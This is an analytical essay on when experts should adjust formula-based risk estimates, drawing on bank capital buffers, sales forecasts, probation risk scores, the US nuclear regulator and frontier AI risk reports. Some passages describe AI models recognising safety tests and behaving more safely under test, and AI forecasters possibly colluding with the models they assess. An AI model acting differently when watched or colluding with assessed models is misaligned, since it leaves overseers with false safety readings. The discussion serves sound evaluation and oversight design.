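- If the gap is between 2 and 10, the guide rises in a straight line, so a gap of 6 gives 1.25%.
- If the gap is above 10, the guide is 2.5% of the bank's assets, weighted by their riskiness.

National authorities must calculate this guide, publish it and take it into account, but they are not to follow it "mechanistically". They may set a different buffer if they explain the decision publicly.

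The Committee's data show why it wanted judgement used alongside the guide. In the UK, the gap passed 2 in the third quarter of 2004 and reached 10 two years later, so the guide would have been at its maximum a year before the crisis. In Germany, the gap averaged about −11 over the year before the crisis, and the guide would have stayed at zero. The Committee attributes the German crisis to international exposures, which an indicator of borrowing inside Germany doesn't measure.

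The guidance also gives authorities a reason to depart from the guide, and anyone can check whether it applies. The gap can rise because national income has fallen, without any lending boom. Suppose debt is 150% of income and the trend is 148%, so the gap is 2 percentage points and the guide is zero. If income falls by 5% and the trend hardly moves, the ratio rises to about 158% and the guide jumps to nearly 2.5%. If the authority followed the guide, banks would have to raise capital during a slump. The authority can justify disregarding this reading by showing that debt didn't grow.

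*From Official Guidelines to Practice* (Döme and Sigmund, 2025) studied how European authorities used their freedom in setting buffers from late 2014 to the end of 2023. It found that two things explained the buffers they set: whether a country had adopted a policy of holding some buffer even in normal times, and how it funded its bank supervisors. Neither the Basel guide nor the extra indicators that the European Systemic Risk Board recommends explained them.

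The same study estimates that strict use of the guide before 2007–2008 would have led European banks to build up between €287 billion and €289 billion of extra capital, more than the €240 billion that governments later spent on supporting financial institutions. This total is an argument for following the formula, but it doesn't show which countries' banks would have held the capital. In 2006 the gap averaged 36 in Spain and −8.6 in Germany, so Spanish banks would have had the maximum buffer, while German banks would have had no buffer to cover their losses.

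Authorities have also used discretion to set larger buffers than the guide gives. Many countries had negative credit-to-GDP gaps between 2015 and 2019, so the guide gave a buffer of zero, and authorities had little to release when the pandemic struck. Some now keep a buffer in normal times as a precaution.

### The case for binding rules

These grounds for questioning a result assume that the person raising them wants an accurate one. A company deciding whether to release a model has a great deal of money at stake, holds most of the data and will usually prefer a lower number. It could almost always use these grounds to dispute the result, because benchmarks saturate quickly, model outputs often mention being tested, and every new model exceeds the range of the old ones in some way. Outsiders can rarely tell whether such an objection is sincere. For example, Anthropic rewrote its policy in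 2026 because preset capability levels had proved ambiguous. The explanation was reasonable, but a company that merely found its thresholds inconvenient could have given the same one.

Honest objections can also bias the estimates. Suppose a rule gives 3% half the time and 1% the other half, when the true risk is always 2%, so its average is correct. A company investigates only the results it dislikes, finds the fault in every 3% and corrects it to 2%, but leaves every 1% alone. Each correction is accurate and well argued, yet the average estimate falls to 1.5%. Checking each correction on its merits wouldn't reveal the bias, because it comes from the choice of which results to examine. A rule that nobody may adjust avoids this bias.

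European regulators had an agreed indicator, a published formula and a duty to explain themselves, but their decisions still followed the funding of bank supervision more closely than they followed the indicator.

A binding rule can also use forecasts instead of crude benchmarks. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes that a government agency or independent body run several AI forecasters with read-only access to every leading company's code, training runs and research notes. Each would estimate the probability of precisely defined disasters if current plans went ahead. One example is a biological incident that kills at least a million people within about a year of a named model's release, with access to that model as a substantial cause. A formula chosen in advance, such as the maximum of the separate risks, would combine the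 forecasts into one figure. If that figure crossed a threshold, it would trigger regulation, most naturally a pause. The company could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed lower for a fixed period. This condition for resuming answers the complaint that regulators find a pause easy to start but hard to end.

Abaluck's proposal deals with several of the grounds for not accepting a calculated result. The rule binds only the response to a forecast, so a forecaster who notices that Cybench is saturated, or that a model has just attacked a company unprompted, can allow for it without anyone's permission. But everything then depends on the forecasters. Abaluck wants them tested against human forecasters first, on frequent events such as the benchmark scores of unreleased models. The results of the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament suggest, however, that success on those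 tests wouldn't show which catastrophe forecasts to trust. Companies or their models might also hide information from the forecasters, and the forecasters might collude with the models they assess. Abaluck proposes audits, penalties and a varied set of forecasters whose identities the companies don't know. The proposal leaves the level of most thresholds to further work.

### Which grounds survive

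The argument for binding rules justifies removing most discretion when the estimate is updated, but it doesn't justify relying on a measurement that no longer works. A rule tied to Cybench would now give the same reading for every leading model. Saturation, leaked questions and readings outside the expected range are therefore still valid reasons not to accept the calculated result. They require little discretion, because a team can write tests for them into the rule in advance. In January, for example, it might decide to replace benchmark A with a named harder one once three new models in a row have scored above 95%. Nobody knows in January whether the change will raise or lower the estimate, so nobody can choose it to get a preferred result. The same approach works when models recognize that they are being tested, provided someone has measured the gap between the test and real use.

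Of the reasons for overriding the calculated result, a claim that an indicator's link to risk has changed is the easiest to abuse, because a clever person can tell a plausible story about almost any indicator. This reason should be accepted only when the evidence comes from people with no stake in the decision and doesn't depend on the disputed reading. "Broken leg" exceptions, where a decisive fact falls outside the calculation, are allowed because nobody can list such facts beforehand, and because a fact that is both decisive and easy to verify leaves little room for self-interest.

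Uncertainty about the ratio is not a good reason to lower the estimate, because a team can decide in advance which point in the range to act on. For example, it could commit to acting on the high-end estimate of 10.9% whenever the experts' ratios for A run from 1.5 to 6. A company that dislikes acting on the high end then has a reason to pay for research that narrows the range.

If decision-makers tend to want a lower number, their remaining discretion should also make it harder to lower the estimate than to raise it. An increase can take effect at once, while a decrease waits until an outsider has checked it. But in the example of the rule that gives 3% or 1%, correcting only the low results would raise the average to 2.5% and delay some safe models. Prompt outside checks would reduce these problems, because the team could then correct the high results as well.

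## How accurate experts are when they adjust a formula

An expert who overrules a formula because of a "broken leg" has to recognise which facts are decisive and judge how far each should move the estimate. Researchers have measured how well people do this in fields where they could compare thousands of changes with the outcomes. Changes to manufacturers' sales forecasts made them slightly more accurate on average, while changes to offenders' risk scores mostly made them less accurate.

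### Clinical and statistical prediction

The oldest studies compare experts with formulas instead of letting the experts adjust the formulas. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) distinguishes two ways of combining information. In clinical prediction, a person thinks a case over informally, perhaps with colleagues, while in mechanical prediction a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the answer. An expert can still supply information to the equation, such as a rating from an interview.

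In 1954, Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons of formulas and experts in predicting outcomes such as success in training and reoffending after parole. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies of health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%. The two were close in the rest. Formulas were still more accurate on average when the experts were experienced.

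These results don't settle whether experts should adjust an AI risk estimate. Many of the formulas took their weights from records of known outcomes, whereas an expert estimated the ratio of 3 for a pass on A. Experts who are less accurate than a formula can also improve its estimate if they have information it leaves out. To find out whether they do, researchers have to study people who see the formula's answer and then change it.

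### Adjusted sales forecasts

Many companies use software to forecast demand for each product, and staff then change the forecasts in meetings. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues studied this practice in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), published in its final version as *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009). They collected about 66,000 forecasts from a retailer and three manufacturers, which made drugs, food and household products. For each product, they had the software's forecast, the final forecast and actual sales. The food company changed 92% of its forecasts, the other two manufacturers just over 60%, and the retailer about 10%.

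The effect depended on the direction of the change. These are the average errors as a percentage of actual sales:

| | Software's forecast | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, forecast raised | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Manufacturers, forecast lowered | 46.9% | 26.6% |
| Retailer, forecast raised | 32.1% | 64.9% |
| Retailer, forecast lowered | 40.9% | 28.5% |

At the manufacturers, about a third of the upward adjustments should have been downward, and another third were too large. The median error for raised forecasts still fell slightly, from 20.2% to 17.6%, so large mistakes caused most of the lost accuracy. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) blame optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encourage. They looked for evidence that staff had merely expected promotions to take effect too early, and found none.

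Overall, the changes reduced the manufacturers' average error by 3.6 percentage points. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that the improvement would have been over 20 points if the companies had barred staff from raising forecasts, but that figure seems to be an average over the decreases alone. Averaged over every forecast that staff changed, as the 3.6 is, the improvement would have been about 9 points, still more than double the actual one.

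Larger changes were more reliable. Among the manufacturers' increases, 74% of the larger half were in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller half. For decreases, the figures were 79% and 63%. Fildes and Goodwin think this is because forecasters risk trouble with senior managers if a large change goes wrong, so they make one only when they have good information. Forecasters make many small changes in response to random movements in the sales graph, or simply to show that they are doing their job. These changes can take up a lot of time. *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems* (Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues, 2011) reports that the drug company spent about 80 person-hours a month on review meetings, yet its changes improved only 51.3% of the forecasts.

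The retailer's upward adjustments were very inaccurate for a different reason. Its staff were often estimating a level of demand that sales would rarely exceed, so that shops wouldn't run out of stock, but they called it a forecast. An expert who raises a 2% risk estimate to 5% "to be safe" makes the same mistake. Her 5% combines how probable she thinks the harm is with how cautious she wants to be, and readers can't separate the two.

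Later data give little reason to think the four companies were unusual. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products, and upward adjustments were again more likely than downward ones to reduce accuracy. There was only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of relevant information the software lacked, and they seemed to respond to irrelevant or less informative cues instead. This weakens the main argument for adjustment, which is that people have useful information that isn't in the formula.

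### Overrides of offender risk scores

In the US federal courts, probation officers use a 15-item score to place people under supervision in one of four risk categories, and they can override the category. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) studied 259,571 people and checked whether police rearrested them within two years. Officers overrode the category for 10.6% of them, and about 99% of the overrides raised it.

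The researchers measured accuracy by how often a person who was rearrested had a higher risk category than a person who wasn't. A tie counts as half, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Reason for override | People | Original category | After override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on sex offences | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policies | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Officer's discretion | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
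| All overrides | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Much of the overall drop in accuracy comes from the policy on sex offences. Officers put 93% of the people it covered in the highest category, so the category could no longer separate those likely to reoffend from the rest. The discretionary overrides are a better test of individual judgement. They reduced accuracy even though each one required a full justification and a supervisor's approval.

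The officers' extra information seems to have added little. After discretionary overrides, the low/moderate category consisted almost entirely of people whom officers had moved up from low, and 7.6% of them were rearrested. The rearrest rate was 20.6% among people whom the score had placed in low/moderate before a discretionary override. Officers also counted some evidence twice, because the score already includes substance abuse and criminal history. They cited substance abuse, their most common reason, in 25% of the cases with a recorded reason, and criminal history in about 10%.

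Closer supervision of people in higher categories may also explain the low rearrest rates, since it may have prevented some crimes and made correct overrides look wrong. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall rearrest rate was 15.0% under both the original and the adjusted categories. But both sets of categories contain the same people and arrests, so the overall rate had to be the same, and the study can't rule out an effect of supervision.

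Studies elsewhere mostly found that overrides reduce accuracy. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* found this in Ontario, where officers overrode 15.4% of scores, raising 94.1% of those. Cohen and colleagues also describe a study of 3,646 people in Canada in which most overrides lowered the risk level, but accuracy still fell among the people affected. In a study of about 11,000 young people in Ohio, the drop in accuracy was not statistically significant.

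Sales staff tended to be too optimistic and probation officers too cautious. Incentives may explain the difference, since colleagues welcome a high sales forecast, while an officer may fear blame if someone she rated as low risk commits a serious crime. The sales results are therefore not a reason to avoid raising an AI risk estimate. A company that wants to release a model would welcome a lower estimate, so decreases deserve the suspicion that Fildes and Goodwin direct at increases in sales forecasts.

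### Requiring a reason, banning small changes and giving advice

The simplest remedies make people pause before they change a forecast. Goodwin (2000) tested three of them in an experiment on forecasting sales that were disturbed by special events. Two improved accuracy: keeping the statistical forecast unless the participant explicitly asked to change it, and requiring participants to record a reason for any change. Asking for the size of the change instead of a new forecast was less successful. Goodwin and colleagues later wrote in a summary of the experiment that requiring a reason reduced the number of unnecessary changes without reducing the number of useful ones.

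Their own experiment in 2011 tested stronger measures. They asked 130 students to forecast a product's sales for 41 months. There were promotions in nine of the months and unreliable rumours from managers in seven. One group could adjust the statistical forecast freely. The software stopped a second group from making small changes, and advised a third to adjust only when there was a promotion. These are the average errors, measured against the sales pattern before the researchers added random noise:

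| | Ordinary months | Rumours | Promotions | All months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical forecast, unchanged | 19.6% | 22.4% | 30.2% | 22.4% |
| Free to adjust | 22.9% | 26.3% | 22.7% | 23.4% |
| Small changes banned | 24.7% | 33.5% | 28.9% | 27.1% |
| Advised when to adjust | 22.8% | 25.4% | 23.5% | 23.4% |

No group beat the unchanged statistical forecast over all the months, although people who were free to adjust it did much better in months with a promotion. If they had changed only the nine forecasts for those months, their average error would have been 20.8%, the best result in the experiment. They had useful information, but they also adjusted the forecasts for months in which nothing relevant had happened.

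The ban on small changes did the most harm. In months with rumours, people blocked from making a small change made a larger one 67% of the time, and 79% of those larger changes reduced accuracy. The ban also discouraged some useful changes during promotions. Large changes had worked well in the companies because people with good information made them, and banning small changes doesn't give anyone better information. A minimum size for adjustments to an AI risk estimate could likewise encourage experts to exaggerate minor objections.

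The software's advice was sound, but when participants wanted to make a change it advised against, they made it anyway more than 77% of the time. Goodwin and colleagues suggest that a short warning may persuade people less than a vivid rumour or their own reasons.

### Limited changes and accountability

People sometimes reject a formula if they can't change it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict how 20 school students had ranked on a mathematics test. Participants knew that a statistical model was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some had to choose between the model's unchanged forecasts and their own. Others could change the model's forecasts if they chose it, either by up to 10 percentiles each or by any amount for any 10 of the 20.

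People were considerably more likely to choose the model if they could modify it, and their forecasts were more accurate as a result. In a second study, the size of the permitted change made little difference to their willingness to use the model. In a third, limiting the changes led to better forecasts after people had received feedback.

The benefit came from getting people to give up their own, less accurate forecasts, and doesn't show that their changes improved the model. The same benefit may not exist when a regulator requires a company to use a formula. But a company that writes its own safety policy can abandon a formula its staff dislike, so letting them adjust it slightly might be worth some loss of accuracy.

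In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often prefer advice from an algorithm to advice from a person. Experienced forecasters relied less on the algorithm's advice, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. Dietvorst and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which most people chose an algorithm until they saw it make mistakes.

In a study published in 2025, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave 991 people an AI assistant to use while answering forecasting questions. Those with a strong assistant were 24% to 28% more accurate than those with a weaker one that offered no numerical forecasts. This shows that AI advice can improve human forecasts, but anyone who wants to adjust an estimate from a dashboard such as AIRO needs evidence that human changes improve the AI forecast.

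Another remedy is to make forecasters justify how they reached a forecast (process accountability) or answer for whether it was right (outcome accountability). In laboratory experiments published in 1996, Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates found that process accountability tended to improve probability judgements, while outcome accountability tended to harm them.

A longer study, published by Welton Chang and colleagues in 2017, complicates this. They randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. People held accountable for outcomes forecast more accurately than people held accountable for their process, and the gap grew over time. But people who had to explain their process shared knowledge that helped others forecast better. Holding people accountable for both kept some of each benefit. The tournament resembles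 professional forecasting more closely than a short experiment does, but its questions had answers within months.

### Which results depend on feedback

An expert who adjusts a catastrophe estimate may never find out whether she was right. Suppose the formula puts the chance of a major cyber incident at 5.8% a year, and an expert lowers it to 2%. A year without an incident is 1.04 times as probable under her estimate as under the formula's (0.98 ÷ 0.942), so it would take about 58 such years to favour her estimate by a factor of 10. An incident in the first year would favour the formula by a factor of only 2.9. If her estimate had led the company to drop or add safeguards, the record would be even harder to interpret, as it is for the probation officers.

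Several of these results depend on feedback that experts don't get when they estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe. A company can correct a forecaster's usual bias only after comparing her past forecasts with outcomes. The finding about large changes probably depends on feedback too. A sales forecaster hesitates to make a large change because her managers will see the sales figures next month, but an expert who cuts a catastrophe estimate by two-thirds won't be checked that way. There is therefore less reason to trust large adjustments to AI risk estimates than large adjustments to sales forecasts. Outcome accountability also requires this feedback, so process accountability is more practical for catastrophes, even though it did worse in the tournament.

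Experts could get some feedback by adjusting forecasts of nearer events, such as benchmark scores or monthly counts of AI-assisted break-ins. If an expert's changes repeatedly made these forecasts worse, there would be good reason to distrust her other changes. Improving the forecasts would be weaker evidence for trusting her other changes, because short-run accuracy had almost no relationship with people's estimates of long-run risks in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament.

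Other checks don't require outcomes. A team can ask for a reason before anyone changes an estimate. Goodwin needed known outcomes to show that this works, though, and nobody can yet confirm that it works as well for catastrophes. The team can also check whether the formula already includes the reason, which would have exposed some of the probation officers' double counting. And it can count how many of its changes raise estimates and how many lower them. If increases and decreases were equally likely, the chance that at least 19 out of 20 independent changes would be decreases is about 1 in 50,000. A count like that would mean either that the formula's estimates were too high or that the team was looking harder for reasons to lower them than to raise them, and the team would need to examine the reasons to tell which.

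## What a justified expert adjustment must contain

A team can examine the reasons for its adjustments only if the experts wrote them down at the time. An adjustment record is a written account of one expert adjustment that gives its evidence, its size and the conditions for withdrawing it. In Goodwin's experiment, having to record a reason prevented some needless changes. But US probation officers had to justify every discretionary override, and their overrides still reduced accuracy. A record therefore needs more than a plausible reason.

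### Six requirements

An expert needs evidence that the formula has not already used. Otherwise she counts the same evidence twice, as the probation officers did when they cited criminal history that was already part of the score.

The expert must also name the input or link that the evidence affects. A colleague can check a claim such as "the model recognised test C" without having a view on what the estimate should be.

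The direction and size of the change should follow from the evidence. If an expert picks a number before looking for support, the evidence has no effect on the result. A team can expose this by converting the change into the likelihood ratio it implies. Lowering an estimate from 5.6% to 3% cuts the odds almost in half, a ratio of 0.53, which is the same as for a model in the cyber example that passes A and then surprisingly fails B. An expert who wants this change because she has a good impression of the company must argue that her impression is as informative as a failed hacking benchmark.

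Upward and downward changes need the same standard of evidence. An outside check can still be required before a decrease takes effect, but not before an increase does, because the check delays the decrease without requiring stronger evidence for it.

The change should be approved by someone who did not build the estimate and who has the authority to refuse it. The people who chose the inputs may not notice a fault in them, or may be reluctant to admit one. A reviewer without authority can notice the fault and still be overruled to meet a release date.

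Every adjustment also needs an expiry date or a condition for withdrawing it, because tests and models change within months. For example, a correction for a faulty test should end when a sound test replaces it. An expiry date ends the adjustment even if nobody remembers to check whether it is still needed.

### Why it is better to correct the input

Suppose C, the safeguard test, proves invalid. The expert could raise the final estimate from 5.6% to 6.8% by hand, or she could change C's ratio from 0.8 to 1. Both methods give 6.8% today, but they differ once another reading arrives. If that reading has a ratio of 3, the corrected calculation gives 18.1%. A team that left C's ratio at 0.8 and kept adding 1.2 percentage points by hand would get 16.2%.

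When a risk model breaks an attack into steps, nobody can tell from the final estimate how much an adjustment should change it. In the earlier chain, an AI model passes A, but attackers get past its safeguards in only a quarter of their attempts. If the safeguards turn out not to work at all, the yearly risk rises from 4.4% to 11.3% when breaking in is the bottleneck, but only from 2.0% to 2.2% when taking control is. An expert who corrects the input for the safeguards can use the risk model to calculate the effect.

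The correction also carries over to any other estimate that uses C. If the expert turns out to be wrong, the team can restore the old ratio without reconstructing what the estimate would have been.

Some facts, like the professor's broken leg, are not part of any input. Adding such a fact as a new input with its own likelihood ratio is still better than overwriting the result, because other experts can then dispute the ratio.

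### Two records for the cyber example

After the model passes A and B and its safeguards hold in C, the estimate is 5.6%, based on ratios of 3, 1.2 and 0.8. An expert then suspects that the model recognised C as a test, so she arranges two comparisons (the results are invented for this example).

In the original test, the model assisted with an attack in 3 of 150 attempts. The testers first switch off the filters that block dangerous requests and repeat the test. The model assists in 4 of 150 attempts, so C gives a reassuring result with or without the filters. The testers then leave the filters off and rewrite the same requests to look like a customer's ordinary work. The model now assists in 61 of 150 attempts, so it most likely refused earlier because it recognised the test.

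If C gives the same reading whether or not the filters are working, the reading is about equally probable whether or not an incident is coming, so its ratio is 1. The revised odds are 3 × 1.2 × 1 = 3.6 to 49, a probability of 6.8%.

The table shows this adjustment beside one that the team should reject:

| | Accepted: 5.6% to 6.8% | Rejected: 5.6% to 3% | Why the rejected record fails |
|---|---|---|---|
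| Evidence | With the filters off, the model assisted in 4 of 150 attempts, and in 61 of 150 when the requests looked like ordinary work | The safeguards held in C, and the company takes safety seriously | The calculation already includes C, and nobody can measure the rest |
| Input affected | C's ratio changes from 0.8 to 1 | None, because the expert changes only the final estimate | Nobody can tell which assumption was wrong |
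| Direction and size | Up, because a reassuring reading no longer counts. Odds of 3.6 to 49 give 6.8% | Down, because 5.6% "seems alarmist" | Nothing in the evidence leads to 3% |
| Same standard | The team also disguised A and B and found no change in the scores | The team looked for faults only in A and B, which raise the estimate | A one-sided search biases the estimate |
| Approval | The head of risk, who did not work on the estimate and can refuse the change | The leader of the team that built the estimate | The leader is judging the team's own work |
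| End | After 90 days, or once the team has run the disguised version of C with the filters on | None | A passing opinion becomes permanent |

The testers had switched the filters off, so the 61 successes show that C was a bad test but not how well the filters work. The accepted record therefore contains no claim that the safeguards are weak, and the expert would have gone beyond her evidence if she had used those successes to argue for a ratio of 2. The disguised test with the filters on will measure them properly, and its result could move the ratio for safeguards back below 1 or above it.

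### How the US nuclear regulator departs from its rules

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long had a formal procedure for setting aside a rule's requirements. It grades inspection findings and performance indicators, such as how often a safety system is unavailable, by colour: green for very low safety significance, white for low, yellow for moderate and red for high. These grades place each plant in one of five columns of a table called the Action Matrix. The column determines how the NRC responds, starting with routine inspections in Column 1.

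The manual for this process, NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), defines a deviation as any response that is inconsistent with the plant's column. A deviation can increase or decrease oversight, and it goes through these steps:

1. The regional office writes a memorandum. It describes the plant's problems, the response the matrix requires, the proposed alternative and the reasons for it.
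2. The head of the region sends the memorandum to the director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, who has to agree.
3. The agency's Executive Director for Operations decides whether to approve it, and informs the commissioners of any approval.
4. The NRC sends the signed memorandum to the plant's operator and then makes it public.
5. Staff write down what caused the deviation and whether the guidance should change.

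The manual specifies that a deviation should change the NRC's response but not the plant's column, so anyone can see what the indicators implied and what the agency did instead.

The NRC has a separate procedure for misleading inputs. For example, it can leave an old design fault out of the matrix if the operator found the fault through a voluntary check, is correcting it within a reasonable time, was unlikely to have found it through routine work, and doesn't have the same weakness in its current practices. A division director can authorise this after consulting headquarters. The NRC still publishes the fault's colour and inspects the repair. So correcting an input under conditions written in advance needs less senior approval than departing from the matrix's result.

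The NRC reduced its response at the Waterford 3 plant. In 2006, the plant's indicator for the high-pressure safety injection system was red, and another for removing leftover heat from the reactor was yellow. The matrix called for the Column 4 response, which includes a large inspection of the whole plant. According to the NRC's *ROP Action Matrix Deviations*, the agency evaluated the risk separately and judged it to be green, so it used the Column 1 response. This resembles the correction to C, because the NRC had evidence that an indicator was an inaccurate measure of the risk. But the published summary gives only the evaluation's conclusion, and a reader would need its figures to judge whether the adjustment from red to green was the right size.

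NRC's list of deviations, last updated in March 2021, contains 23 from 2002 to 2015 and none after that. Judging by the descriptions, 17 increased oversight and six reduced or postponed it. One of the six concerned the Monticello plant in 2015. A new security finding would have moved the plant to Column 4, but NRC (2015) explained that recent improvements made this unnecessary. According to the agency's list, the plant moved to Column 2 instead. The current manual rules out this kind of column change.

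The Indian Point plant shows how an expiry date works. In October 2005, the NRC approved a deviation to give the plant extra oversight because of contaminated groundwater and problems with its alert system. The NRC had to renew the deviation in 2006, 2007 and 2008 because the plant hadn't met the conditions for ending it. By the last renewal, only the groundwater problem remained. Repeated deviations can also reveal a gap in the rules. After several plants needed extra oversight while recovering from serious problems, the NRC rewrote its manual to allow such oversight without a deviation.

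This procedure would be harder to copy inside an AI company, because the company's chief executive has a stake in the result. The NRC's executive director doesn't own the plants and loses no revenue when an inspection finds a fault.

### Google DeepMind's above-trend score

The size of an adjustment can be hard to derive, as a recent dispute over the cause of a high score shows. Google DeepMind tracks its models with an internal index built from 92 tests. In October 2026, its new Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend. One possible reason was that AI had begun to speed up AI research, which could make every other risk grow faster. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), the company instead credited greater investment and computing power, and rated the risk from AI-driven acceleration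 as low for now.

The company had some evidence for this. It surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists and found no significant acceleration of research as a whole. AI wrote over 75% of its production code, but people still had to amend about 88% of code changes. The share of changes that agents handled entirely had risen from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. Researchers still chose the research directions, designed the experiments and diagnosed problems in training.

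The index itself was less conclusive. It rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. That is 30% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the company can't rule out chance. Nor does the result show that progress stayed the same, since about six months of data could easily be too little to detect a real acceleration.

DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different emphasis in November. He told the *Financial Times* that advances in recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) had led to faster development and better performance, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had earlier taken a position between the two. Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* reports that he considered the industry "pretty far from the end state"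 of self-improvement, but said that AI agents already helped researchers with various parts of model development.

These statements can all be true. Kavukcuoglu was discussing several releases, including one from November, while the October report covered Argon. AI can also be a major factor in progress without making it faster than before, if new gains are getting harder to find and researchers need AI just to keep up the old pace.

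The two explanations also overlap, because research agents need computing power. Vihan Jain, who leads DeepMind's work on self-improvement, described a team that asks for an allowance of Argon's time instead of raw chips. If the company buys more chips and uses them to run agents, someone could credit the resulting progress to either compute or AI. Anyone who separates the two explanations must state which one this spending counts toward.

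### What evidence would settle the explanation

A record of research compute would be a start. Suppose past data show that the index gains 0.15 points each time research compute doubles. If compute had doubled every 12 months before April and every six months afterwards, its contribution to the index would have risen from 0.0125 to 0.025 points a month. That would explain a little under half of the 0.027-point increase in the monthly rate. More staff, AI assistance or chance would have to explain the rest.

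Surveys alone can't fill this gap. When METR studied Anthropic, employees who used the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, but the company's benchmark scores were growing at only 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. People may overrate the help they get, or finish their own tasks quickly and then wait for an experiment to run. DeepMind's 12 respondents could also be wrong, in either direction.

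METR, which had access to internal data, was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. This shows that an outsider with enough access can at least narrow down the causes. But companies also use compute for experiments and agents, not just training.

The choice of models also matters. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate. The unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend. DeepMind's trend would be more convincing if it included every large model the company had trained, released or not.

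OpenAI has tried to put AI assistance and compute on the same scale. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a survey that asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. The answers show how much researchers value the agents, which may differ from how much the agents contribute.

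In the same report, OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. If AI is driving progress, the speed-up should be greatest in the work that agents do well and should follow improvements in the agents, whereas if compute is the cause, progress should pick up when new chips arrive.

An experiment would provide the strongest evidence. A company could randomly assign its newest agents to half of several dozen similar research projects and last year's agents to the other half, giving each project the same total compute, including whatever the agents use. A large difference in progress after three months would support Kavukcuoglu's explanation, and a small one would support the October report. Half the teams would lose their best tools, but a small version of the experiment might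 be worthwhile when the answer affects an estimate of catastrophic risk.

DeepMind could also state what would make it withdraw its explanation. For example, it could commit to revising the October judgement if its next two models also scored above the trend while its compute grew no faster than before. People could then check the explanation against later models instead of guessing at the company's motives.

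### The incentive to report a low risk

Koessler and colleagues see a benefit in setting the acceptable level of risk before anyone estimates the actual level, because it prevents people from deciding that a risk is acceptable just because they want to take it. But, as the researchers feared, it also gives those people a reason to underestimate the risk instead.

Suppose a company has promised to delay a release if the estimate reaches 6%. At 5.6% it can go ahead, but correcting C raises the estimate to 6.8%, which requires a delay. The estimate could stay at 5.6% without anyone lying, just because C's reading was welcome and nobody thought to disguise the test. A team can reduce this bias by deciding in advance to run the same validity checks on every indicator, including those with reassuring readings.

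A public account can also understate a risk because of choices made for other reasons. METR compared Anthropic's August 2026 public risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic also removed details from METR's own findings. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. The concern about helping others is serious, but readers of the public report still had too low an estimate of the acceleration.

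Companies sometimes have a reason to overstate acceleration. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, expects to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026. Mint reports that investors are worried about the return. The prospect of AI that improves itself encourages them, though it alarms a safety regulator. An analyst therefore can't correct a company's statement by assuming that companies always play down the risk.

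### Who makes the final judgement

Anthropic decides for itself whether its models have crossed its thresholds. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold for automated research is met "if we determine" that AI could replace Anthropic's researchers or that the rate of progress has doubled, plausibly because of automation.

People could honestly disagree about what METR's estimate of 1.9 shows, because its interval extends well above and below 2. According to Zvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold for dramatic acceleration had apparently already been crossed. Someone else could point out that 1.9 is less than 2. In November, McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but found it hard to say by how much. He promised a report on where the company stood against its policy.

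Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under version 2, from October 2024, that officer and the chief executive made the final determination on capability thresholds.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework separates advice from decisions. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or an appointee, makes the final decision, which the board can reverse.

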